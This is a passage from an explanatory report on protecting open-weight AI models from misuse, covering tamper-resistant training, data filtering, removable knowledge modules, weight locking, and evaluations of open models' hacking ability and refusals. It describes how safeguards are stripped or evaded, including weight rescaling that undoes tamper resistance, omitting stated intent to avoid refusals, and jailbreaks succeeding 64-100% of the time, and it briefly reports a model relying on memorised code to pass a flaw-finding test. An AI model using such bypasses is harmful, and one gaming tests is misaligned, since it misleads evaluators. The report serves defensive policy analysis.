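λ₁ × average of *L*harm(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *L*useful(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. The penalty *L*harm is low when the attacked model still does badly on the dangerous material. The penalty *L*useful is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was before. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two goals. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues counted the first goal four times as heavily as the second.

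The choice of *L*harm mattered a great deal. When the method rewarded errors by the attacked model, the model learned to disrupt the attacker's first few steps, but then its resistance failed. Rewarding uncertainty instead, so that the attacked model spread its guesses evenly, suppressed the ability throughout the simulated attack.

The table shows Llama-3-8B's scores on each subject before and after as many as 26 kinds of attack, most of them 500 steps long. The last two columns show its accuracy on unrelated exam questions.

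| Subject | Dangerous subject, no defence | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, no defence | Other subjects, with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

These scores after attack are far better than RMU's 64.9% in biology. But accuracy on subjects unrelated to weapons fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss that a developer competing for customers would be reluctant to accept.

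TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training, and its score on a test of conversation dropped from 8.1 to 6.3. As with unlearning, it seems easier to keep knowledge out of a model than to keep the model refusing harmful requests.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that their protection was weaker against some kinds of attack not used in the model's training. They expected later work to close these gaps, but other researchers have repeatedly broken published defences, including ones designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues observe that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of training examples or more, while outside tests find that the best methods withstand several hundred training steps. The defences that last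 longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper, who has worked on such methods for years, says the research "hasn't been going so well".

### Filtering the training data

If developers can't reliably remove knowledge from a trained model, they can try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without the material most closely related to biological weapons.

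The filter works in two stages. A simple program first checks every document against a list of technical terms. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. A small AI classifier then checks the rest and removes those that are about the unwanted subject, so that a school biology lesson can stay. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

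The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder form of the biology test, which doesn't show the options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability in other subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject. The scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. By this measure, filtering resisted tampering more than ten times as well as the best methods that developers apply after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the knowledge.

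Casper said in a University of Oxford press statement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong. O'Brien states in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, an online summary of the research, that retraining can improve performance. The models were also small, had not been trained as chatbots and answered only test questions, so the experiment doesn't closely resemble someone using a leading model to plan an attack.

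Ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They put more hope in the difficulty of finding the data. Creating WMDP and its accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble because few people have the expertise. That is a real obstacle for an individual, but anyone who assembled such a collection could reuse it on the next filtered model and share it with others.

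Other evidence on filtering is mixed. O'Brien says Anthropic reached similar results with a different method, but has trouble reconciling them with OpenAI's finding that filtering did little for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect the details of the filter matter, and complain that developers rarely publish how much they removed. Filtering also appears to do little against toxic language or a general willingness to help with harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because these tendencies don't depend on precise facts found in a small share of documents.

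Filtering may work better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. When researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, models with 35 million to 3 billion weights got worse at predicting viral proteins but no worse at predicting others, and the decline was greatest in the larger models. Even 3 billion weights is small by current standards.

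*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with regular training steps that push the model to get worse at the unwanted subject during pretraining. The paper uses medicine as a harmless stand-in for that subject. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did when filtering was the only safeguard. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at the text it was meant to learn, though this effect was smaller in larger models.

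### The dispute over filtering

In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues argued that O'Brien's models seemed to resist tampering because of how their weights happened to represent what the models compute, and that filtering itself may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect".

A model with a single adjustable number shows how this could happen. Suppose that the model multiplies whatever it receives by 2. One version stores the number 2 and computes

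output = 2 × input.

Another version stores the number 20 and has a fixed factor of 0.1 built in:

output = 0.1 × 20 × input.

The two versions give the same output for every input, so no test of their behaviour could distinguish them. Someone wants to retrain each to multiply by 3, using an input of 1 and measuring the error as ½(output − 3)². Ordinary training changes the stored number in proportion to how sensitive the error is to it, here with a step size of 0.1.

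- In the first version, raising the stored number by a small amount lowers the error at a rate of 1. The stored number goes from 2 to 2.1, and the output goes from 2 to 2.1.
- In the second version, the factor of 0.1 weakens the response, so the error falls at a rate of only 0.1. The stored number goes from 20 to 20.01, and the output goes from 2 to 0.1 × 20.01 = 2.001.

The first version has moved 0.1 towards its goal and the second only 0.001. The difference is 100-fold because the factor of 0.1 both weakens the signal to the stored number and shrinks the effect of the change on the output, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Closing half the distance to 3 takes 7 steps in the first version and 693 in the second. Yet the second version started no further from multiplying by 3 than the first. Anyone could remove the protection by rewriting the second version as the first, without new data or any training.

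Large models have many equivalent forms of this kind. Rosati and colleagues took O'Brien's strictly filtered model and the unfiltered one, rescaled some of their weights without changing their outputs, and retrained them on the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs and the median number of steps each model took to reach 60% on its training questions.

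| Model | Training questions | New questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, rescaling eliminated the advantage of filtering and made the unfiltered model, which was trained on all the dangerous material, look more resistant than the filtered one. Rescaling also weakened unlearning in a much smaller model. After Rosati and colleagues removed a skill from that model, rescaling cut the training needed to recover it from 280 steps to 25, although they report this comparison for only one run.

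They also give a more general argument that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. Their example is a model with a single weight, set to zero, whose task is to repeat its input. Its output is always zero and so contains no information about the right answer. Yet a single training step can move the weight to one, which makes every answer right.

This argument is sound, but the experiment does not show that filtering is useless. On new questions, which are a better test of real knowledge, the faster filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. Rescaling had closed about 60% of the original gap. The remaining difference could be chance, since there were only three runs and their scores varied by around five points, but so could part of the improvement. The headline result also compares a filtered model that the researchers had sped up with an unfiltered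 one that they had not. By their own reasoning, a fair comparison would use the fastest form of each.

The attacks also differed in that O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on scientific papers for thousands of steps, while Rosati and colleagues used test questions for a few hundred. The example's arithmetic holds exactly for the simplest kind of training, but Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds need their own analysis. So it remains unclear how far rescaling would explain the result from the longer retraining. Rosati and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in their paper than in their opening claim, limiting their conclusion to these runs and this amount of retraining and accepting that filtering and unlearning can still be useful.

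Despite the dispute, it still seems true that a filtered model has less knowledge when its developer releases it, and that anyone who wants to train it on the missing subject must find suitable data, which rescaling does not supply. But the number of steps is a poor basis for a safety claim. If a regulator accepted models that withstood 10,000 steps of retraining, a developer could pass by rescaling an unfiltered model, perhaps without meaning to. The newer results from Glarou and Jaggi, who measure resistance by how much text an attacker needs, are open to the same doubt until someone tests their models in other forms.

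### What filtering cannot do

A model doesn't need to remember a fact if the user can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with an AI model's help and gave their models the relevant scientific abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even though the abstract contained the answer, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined supplied documents with retraining.

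O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can look something up, a person can too, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a long project where the hard part is knowing what to search for and how to put the pieces together. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers online, and Casper and colleagues expect the same to be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large models. If they are right, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would still be at some disadvantage even with a search engine.

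A clever model might also infer what the filter removed. One commenter on O'Brien's summary argues that general physics and chemistry, along with scattered mentions in news and fiction, may be enough to reconstruct dangerous knowledge, and that preventing this would mean crippling the model's reasoning. The commenter conceded in 2025 that language models were bad at such inferences. The objection is stronger now that models reason much better, and an experiment on models with 6.9 billion weights can't rule it out.

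Skills that are both dangerous and useful present the greatest difficulty. Most users never need advanced virology, so a developer can remove that knowledge and disappoint only a few specialists. Finding software flaws is different because, as Mowshowitz argues, the same skill is used to repair programs and to attack them. A filter strict enough to remove it would probably also damage the model's ability to program, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

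Casper and colleagues list the separation of offensive hacking from defence as an open question. TAR held down scores on WMDP's computer security questions, but that doesn't settle the matter, because those questions test what a model knows about the field, not whether it can find a new flaw in a real program. O'Brien considers the separation "plausibly difficult", but had expected biology to be difficult too and thinks success would be valuable enough to justify trying.

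### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

With filtering, a developer that wants to offer virology knowledge to vaccine researchers and withhold it from everyone else would need to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) explains how GRAM, a method from AE Studio and Anthropic, produces both from a single training run.

The researchers add several small modules to each layer of an ordinary network, one for each sensitive subject, and sort the training data by subject. Training on general text updates the shared core. Training on virology text switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the core only some of the time, so knowledge of viruses collects in the module. The developer can then remove that module to produce a model without virology.

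The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four removable modules, covering virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for private code. The model kept almost all its general ability. With a module removed, it resisted retraining about as well as a filtered model and much better than one that had been through unlearning. One training run produced five versions of the model, so the method needed a fifth of the training that filtering would have required.

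Roland and colleagues measure a model's ability in a subject by comparison with a standard model partway through its training, so a score of 0.6 means that the model is as good at the subject as the standard model was after 60% of its training. Real datasets are often missing labels, so they also tried labelling only half the data. GRAM then scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering scored 0.85, because a filter lets unlabelled virology into the rest of the training data. With GRAM, most of the knowledge from unlabelled text still ended up in the right module. This tolerance of missing labels may be the method's best feature, since nobody can label the whole internet correctly.

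However, the retraining attack in these tests was very mild. It used about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the ability. They found that removal became more thorough with size in models of up to 5 billion weights, but they don't know whether this continues in leading models, or whether later training as a chatbot would blur the boundaries between modules. Someone who downloads a model without its virology module can also teach it virology again, as with a filtered model. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily, so for hacking, removing modules offers little improvement over filtering.

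A company could still use the method to sell the complete model through a monitored service and publish the version without the modules. This would save the company the expense of a second training run, giving it an incentive to publish something safer.

Developers who have already trained a model can't use GRAM. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a method for them called REX, which works with models that divide their knowledge among many "experts", only a few of which are active at a time. REX adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them and deletes them before release. Some of that knowledge stays in the original experts, so REX also lightly applies RMU, the unlearning method that was so easily reversed in Llama-3-8B. How well REX resists tampering therefore depends on how little hazardous knowledge is left for RMU to suppress.

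### Locking the weights

Encryption protects the weights themselves instead of changing what the model knows. *Tessera* (2026) describes how this could work on a phone or other small device. At the factory, each chip receives a pair of matching keys, one public and one kept in a sealed part of the chip where no software can read it. The developer scrambles the model's weights with a secret code, then scrambles that code with the chip's public key. Because only that chip can recover the code and unscramble the weights as it uses them, a copy of the file is useless on any other machine.

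Other schemes alter the model so that it runs anywhere but works properly only with the right key. Under *LLA* (2025), a wrong key badly degrades the model's answers. The lock works with existing models and needs no retraining, but it requires chips with a small extra component. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a more extreme option, in which a manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the silicon so nobody can separate the model from the chip.

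With the correct key, such a model should be about as capable as before, but the user loses the freedom to inspect it, adapt it and run it on any machine, which is the main reason for wanting open weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) finds that fine-tuning a locked model for a new purpose often disables the lock, and proposes a design in which authorised users change only a small part of the network so that the lock on the rest stays intact.

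The guarantees are also weaker than the word "encryption" suggests. *LoREnc* (2026), which scrambles only part of a model, aims to make the weights hard to recover in practice but offers no mathematical proof that they can't be recovered. It also doesn't consider physical attacks on the chip or stolen keys. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) points out that if someone extracts the weights, the developer can cancel the device's keys and stop future updates but can't get the weights back.

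Most of these schemes are meant to stop customers from copying a product. Preventing misuse is harder, because the person asking for help with a weapon may be a paying customer with a valid key. The lock would help only if it also stopped that customer from changing the weights to remove the refusals, and even then the customer might get past the refusals with a jailbreak.

Another idea is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. A developer could publish a scrambled model but control the service that prepares each request for it, and so could turn users away. According to Casper and colleagues, current systems can handle models with only tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3 is about 100,000 times larger. Casper and colleagues think hardware locks and homomorphic encryption could be useful in niche cases or as a step toward a full release,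 but they don't count either as an open-weight release because users can't run the full model independently.

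## How much danger does the removal of safeguards add?

The danger added by removing a model's safeguards depends on what the altered model lets people do that they could not have done otherwise. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk, which is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model's weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't.

### Choosing a comparison

Suppose 1,000 people will attempt a certain kind of attack this year. Without AI, 10 of them would succeed. With existing closed and open models, 14 would. A new open model would raise the number to 17 if its refusals held, and to 20 once somebody had removed them.

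In a made-up example, an altered model leads to 10 more attacks than there would be in a world without AI, and 6 more than there would be with existing tools. Removing the refusals accounts for 3 of those 6, because the other 3 would happen even if the more capable model were published unaltered. Two people could agree on all of this and still give very different estimates of the danger, depending on which comparison they use.

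Comparing a new model only with existing open models usually gives a low estimate of the added danger. It also lets the baseline rise with each release, an objection Mowshowitz raised about gpt-oss. The next developer will start from 20 attacks instead of 14.

A comparison with closed models has to account for their weaknesses. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Someone without an altered open model may therefore still get help from a closed one, at least for a while.

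Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that, even without AI, researchers can already find many of the flaws that models like Mythos find. Those researchers are skilled, but Anthropic reports that some of its engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack in the morning. A model may add little to what an expert can do but a great deal to what a beginner can do, and an average over both would hide this difference.

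### How far open models trail in hacking

Most of the measurements concern hacking. Testers often express them as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

AISI's July 2026 study used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran models through a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

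The tests put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper, with a full-length run on the network costing an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders, so a real company should be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

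The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that also tests models, reached a similar result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. One of its tests was ExploitBench, in which a model gets a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in Chrome and tries to turn it into an attack. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, a model earns partial credit for progress through five levels, the last of which is running any command on the target.

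Z.ai used the same benchmark for GLM-5.3 in August and published the results, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports alongside those of its rivals:

| Model | Score in CAISI's tests | Score in Z.ai's tests |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | – | 32.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | – | 54.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – |
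| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 76.5% |
| Mythos 5 | – | 78.0% |

The two columns come from different set-ups, but GLM-5.2's scores in them differ by only three points. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have come close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. By then, the closed companies had developed stronger models. In a timed test that Baptista and Chen describe, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247.

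Z.ai benefits from high scores, but others have confirmed the jump. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In an assessment on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Anthropic's own study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), followed twelve days later. It found that GLM-5.3 produced working browser attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic sells closed models, so it had a commercial reason to present an open competitor as dangerous, but its conclusion about raw ability agrees with the scores that Z.ai advertised.

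Irregular, a company that tests AI security, gave GLM-5.3 the harder task of planning and carrying out 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model. Closed models had started to show this kind of progress about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

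Irregular also found that some hacking scores may be unreliable. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which makes a planted change easy to spot. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean version to compare against. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memory too, so the problem affects estimates of how dangerous models are more than estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

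Not every large open model does this well. In July AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, and it never reached the top level. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* takes this as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". The result was fair evidence about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3, released a month later, did much better on the same benchmark. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. According to Digital Today, AISI had earlier recorded averages of 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, so even this weak result put Kimi K3 only about five months behind closed models.

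In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months, as it notes in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. For general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The estimates for hacking compare as follows:

| Evaluator | Open model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
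| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models | Leading closed models | 6–7 months |

The longest lags come mostly from tests that require sustained work. An open model may match a closed one at single tasks and still fail partway through a long attack.

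The faster the leading models improve, the larger the gap in ability that a given lag represents. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that by February 2026 AISI estimated hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, and that the best models then beat that pace. If ability doubles every *d* months, a model that is *m* months behind trails by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*). When *d* is 4.7, a four-month lag means a factor of 1.8 and a seven-month lag a factor of 2.8. That is a large advantage for defenders who can use the best closed models, but it gives no lasting protection against any particular ability, because open models reach the same level a few months later.

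### What the refusals were preventing

These results mostly measure the danger of publishing a capable model, rather than how much danger removing its safeguards adds. For the GLM models, the evidence on this added danger at first looks contradictory.

SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test with it. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests and that public jailbreaks did little to reduce its refusals.

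The difference probably comes from what the testers asked. CAISI wrote 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It never refused CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build an attack step by step but mentioned no victim. SaferAI's hacking tasks appear to have been more like the ExploitBench tasks. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to a stated bad intention than to the dangerous work itself, and an attacker can leave the intention out.

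GLM-5.3 is no stricter, and it refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even at the lower rate, the safeguards offer little protection, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 64% chance of success, the probability that at least one of three would succeed is 1 − 0.36³, or about 95%. In practice, a model that refuses one version of a request may be more likely to refuse the next, which would lower that probability somewhat.

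For hacking with these two models, then, removing the refusals adds little danger, because the models refused little to begin with. Most of the danger was already there when Z.ai published the weights. An altered copy does save an attacker the trouble of rephrasing requests, and it is less likely to stop partway through an automated job.

Removing safeguards would add more danger in the case of a model like Nvidia's Nemotron, which refused all of Alice's dangerous requests before alteration and none afterwards. The better a developer's refusal training, the more danger its removal adds. Good refusal training is still worthwhile, because it stops people who never look for an altered copy.

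Removing safeguards could also make a model less capable, which would reduce the danger, but the evidence on this is thin. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the original GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Abliteration reported the same score for its altered version. Either removing the refusals made no difference on this test, or the company repeated Z.ai's number for the unaltered model.

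### A test of help for terrorists

In July 2026 a counterterrorism organisation published the first results of a benchmark that measures how willing AI models are to help terrorists. Its testers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation had identified. Each model got one chance to answer, without any jailbreak or follow-up question.

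The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. They refused about four in five questions about explosives but answered about two-thirds of those about topics like operational security and planning, perhaps because developers had trained them mainly on the obvious topics.

The testers also worded each request in several ways without changing its technical content. Models complied 17% of the time when the user admitted to wanting to cause harm, and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher. This fits the explanation for GLM-5.2's mixed results. An altered model therefore adds less for a user who can lie convincingly to an unaltered one.

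Two of the 27 models were altered versions that anyone could download. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with all of them. These rates are more than five times the benchmark average for users who admit to a harmful purpose, but only a little over twice the average for users who pose as researchers. Comparing each altered model with its own original would be fairer, since the average covers very different models.

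The organisation also tried to measure marginal risk directly. For each request, it had software search the web for what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded the model's answer against the result. About a third of answers gave more help than the search did. This is a better standard than counting refusals, but it still involves grading text, and nobody tried to use the answers. An answer that contains more than a web search might still be useless to someone without the skill or equipment to act on it.

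Open models as a group did not do clearly worse than closed ones. Falcon3, an Emirati open model, was among the safest, along with Claude. The important difference is that after release, someone can make Falcon3 as compliant as the two altered models, which nobody can do to a copy of Claude.

### Biology

The evidence on biology is much weaker. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in greater detail than American ones. SaferAI found that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biological tasks. Both results suggest that an open model is closer to the leading closed models in ability than in how it limits answers to sensitive questions.

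Neither shows that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon. CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether the answer is right. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would do badly on this test, even though it might waste an attacker's time. CAISI also tested only models with their refusals intact, so it describes its results as a lower bound.

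The terrorism benchmark checked the accuracy of answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what the web search found, and nine gave accurate material that someone could act on. But the published description of that material concerns explosives. Making a bomb takes very different skills from making a virus, so these figures can't be used to estimate the risk from biological weapons.

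A more convincing experiment would recruit people without laboratory training, give half of them an altered open model and the other half only a search engine, and have both groups attempt harmless procedures that need the same skills as dangerous ones. The evaluations of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 didn't do this, so they don't show whether the refusals on biology were holding back useful help or mostly text of little practical value.

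GLM-5.3's rapid progress in hacking doesn't settle this either. Z.ai trained the model in simulated environments that rewarded it for finding flaws. A computer can immediately check whether an attack on a program works, but it can't do the same for a biological procedure. The model's scores on general scientific knowledge were unremarkable, and AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities.

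### Recorded misuse

If altered models were as dangerous as some people fear, one would expect attacks. In early October 2026, Lambert saw "little public evidence that much has changed" since the release of GLM-5.3. He considered this a real test because people who had warned about open models had made a prediction that could prove false.

The events of late October give more cause for concern, but they don't clearly refute Lambert. The flaws behind the name "Black October" included serious ones in PHP and in GitLab, a service for storing code. But a disclosure means only that someone found a flaw and reported it, and that person may well have been a defender using a closed model. Lambert takes reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

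That same month, attackers stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). The thieves hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal argued that the other steps needed no AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). Neither account establishes that an altered open model played a part. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency firms have suffered large thefts for many years, so such thefts are a poor indicator of anything new.

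There is more of a record for terrorism. The organisation behind the benchmark has counted more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths and involving at least 11 tools. The count doesn't separate open models from closed ones or altered models from originals, and it can't show which attacks would have happened anyway.

The absence of attacks traced to open models is weak evidence of safety, because such attacks are hard to trace. Anthropic has described criminals and spies who used its closed models to run hacking campaigns, and it could do so because it saw their requests. When an attacker runs a model privately, investigators have only what the attack leaves behind. They may recover malicious code but be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

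Suppose attackers carry out *r* serious attacks a month with an open model, and investigators publicly trace a share *q* of them to the model. If the attacks are independent, the chance of a month with no traced attack is about e^(−*rq*). With ten attacks a month and a 5% chance of tracing each, this is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so most months would have no traced attack. With 100 attacks a month at the same tracing rate, it would be e^(−5), or 0.7%.

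Lambert's observation is therefore evidence against a sudden flood of attacks, but not against the steady increase he expected. An equally quiet record a year after the release would be considerably stronger evidence than one after five weeks.

None of this works for rare disasters. If altered models created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. Yet there would still be a 99% chance of going ten years without one. The absence of biological attacks so far is therefore compatible with a risk that most people would consider far too high.

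### How long defenders had

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, describes how the company withheld it from commercial release. It let selected organisations use the model to repair important software under a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks. The head start works out as follows:

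- From 7 April to the launch on 14 August is 129 days.
- The two-week delay moves the release of the weights to about 28 August, which makes 143 days, or a little over 20 weeks.
- Abliteration began selling its altered version on 31 August, three days later.

Defenders thus had a little under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of an open model with roughly the same ability to build attacks. Only about a tenth of that time came from Z.ai's decision to wait, and the rest was the time it took a competitor to catch up.

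Organisations in Project Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Spread over 143 days, that would be about 70 a day. Someone then has to confirm each flaw, write a fix and test it, and everyone who runs the program has to install the new version. Defenders outside the project had no access to Mythos Preview, although Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5, another closed model from April, matched it on a range of tests.

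The repairs also create a danger, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In one case, an attacker could have stolen files from a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a web page.

If a program's users receive a fix 14 days after its developers publish it, and attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw, the fix arrives first. If a model cuts the attackers' work to three days, users are exposed for 11 days, and giving the developers a better model doesn't help unless they also deliver updates faster. So the 143 days helped with flaws that defenders had found and fixed everywhere by the end of August. For flaws they fix later, the delay between publishing the fix and installing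 it matters instead.

Lambert is right that an attacker with a working browser exploit still has to get victims to visit a malicious page and avoid detection afterwards, but criminals knew how to do both long before they had AI.

### Who gains more from wide access

AI models can also help defenders. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. If the projects' owners fix them, the software will be safer against all attackers, whether or not they use AI.

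But the benefit of publishing weights, like the risk, should be compared with what is possible without publishing them. Z.ai announced these discoveries while the weights were still private, and the partners in Project Glasswing found their 10,000 flaws with a closed model, so neither result required open weights. A public release most helps defenders when closed services refuse their requests, exclude them or can't be trusted with their secret data, as when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agent. There are probably many such defenders, but far fewer than all defenders.

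For attackers, the difference between open and closed models is larger. Saxe, who favours wide access, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on closed models, because specialised teams would watch and block them. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but a private AI agent could help with many tasks at once, so one person might manage several break-ins at the same time.

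Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies that this overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

Both may be right about different defenders. A large technology company can run the best models on its own code and send out a fix overnight. A hospital may depend on old equipment whose maker no longer supplies fixes, and a model that finds flaws in that equipment helps only the people who want to exploit them. Wide access therefore probably favours attackers in the short run and wherever software is slow to change. It could favour defenders later, once they have fixed the old flaws, although new programs will keep introducing new ones.

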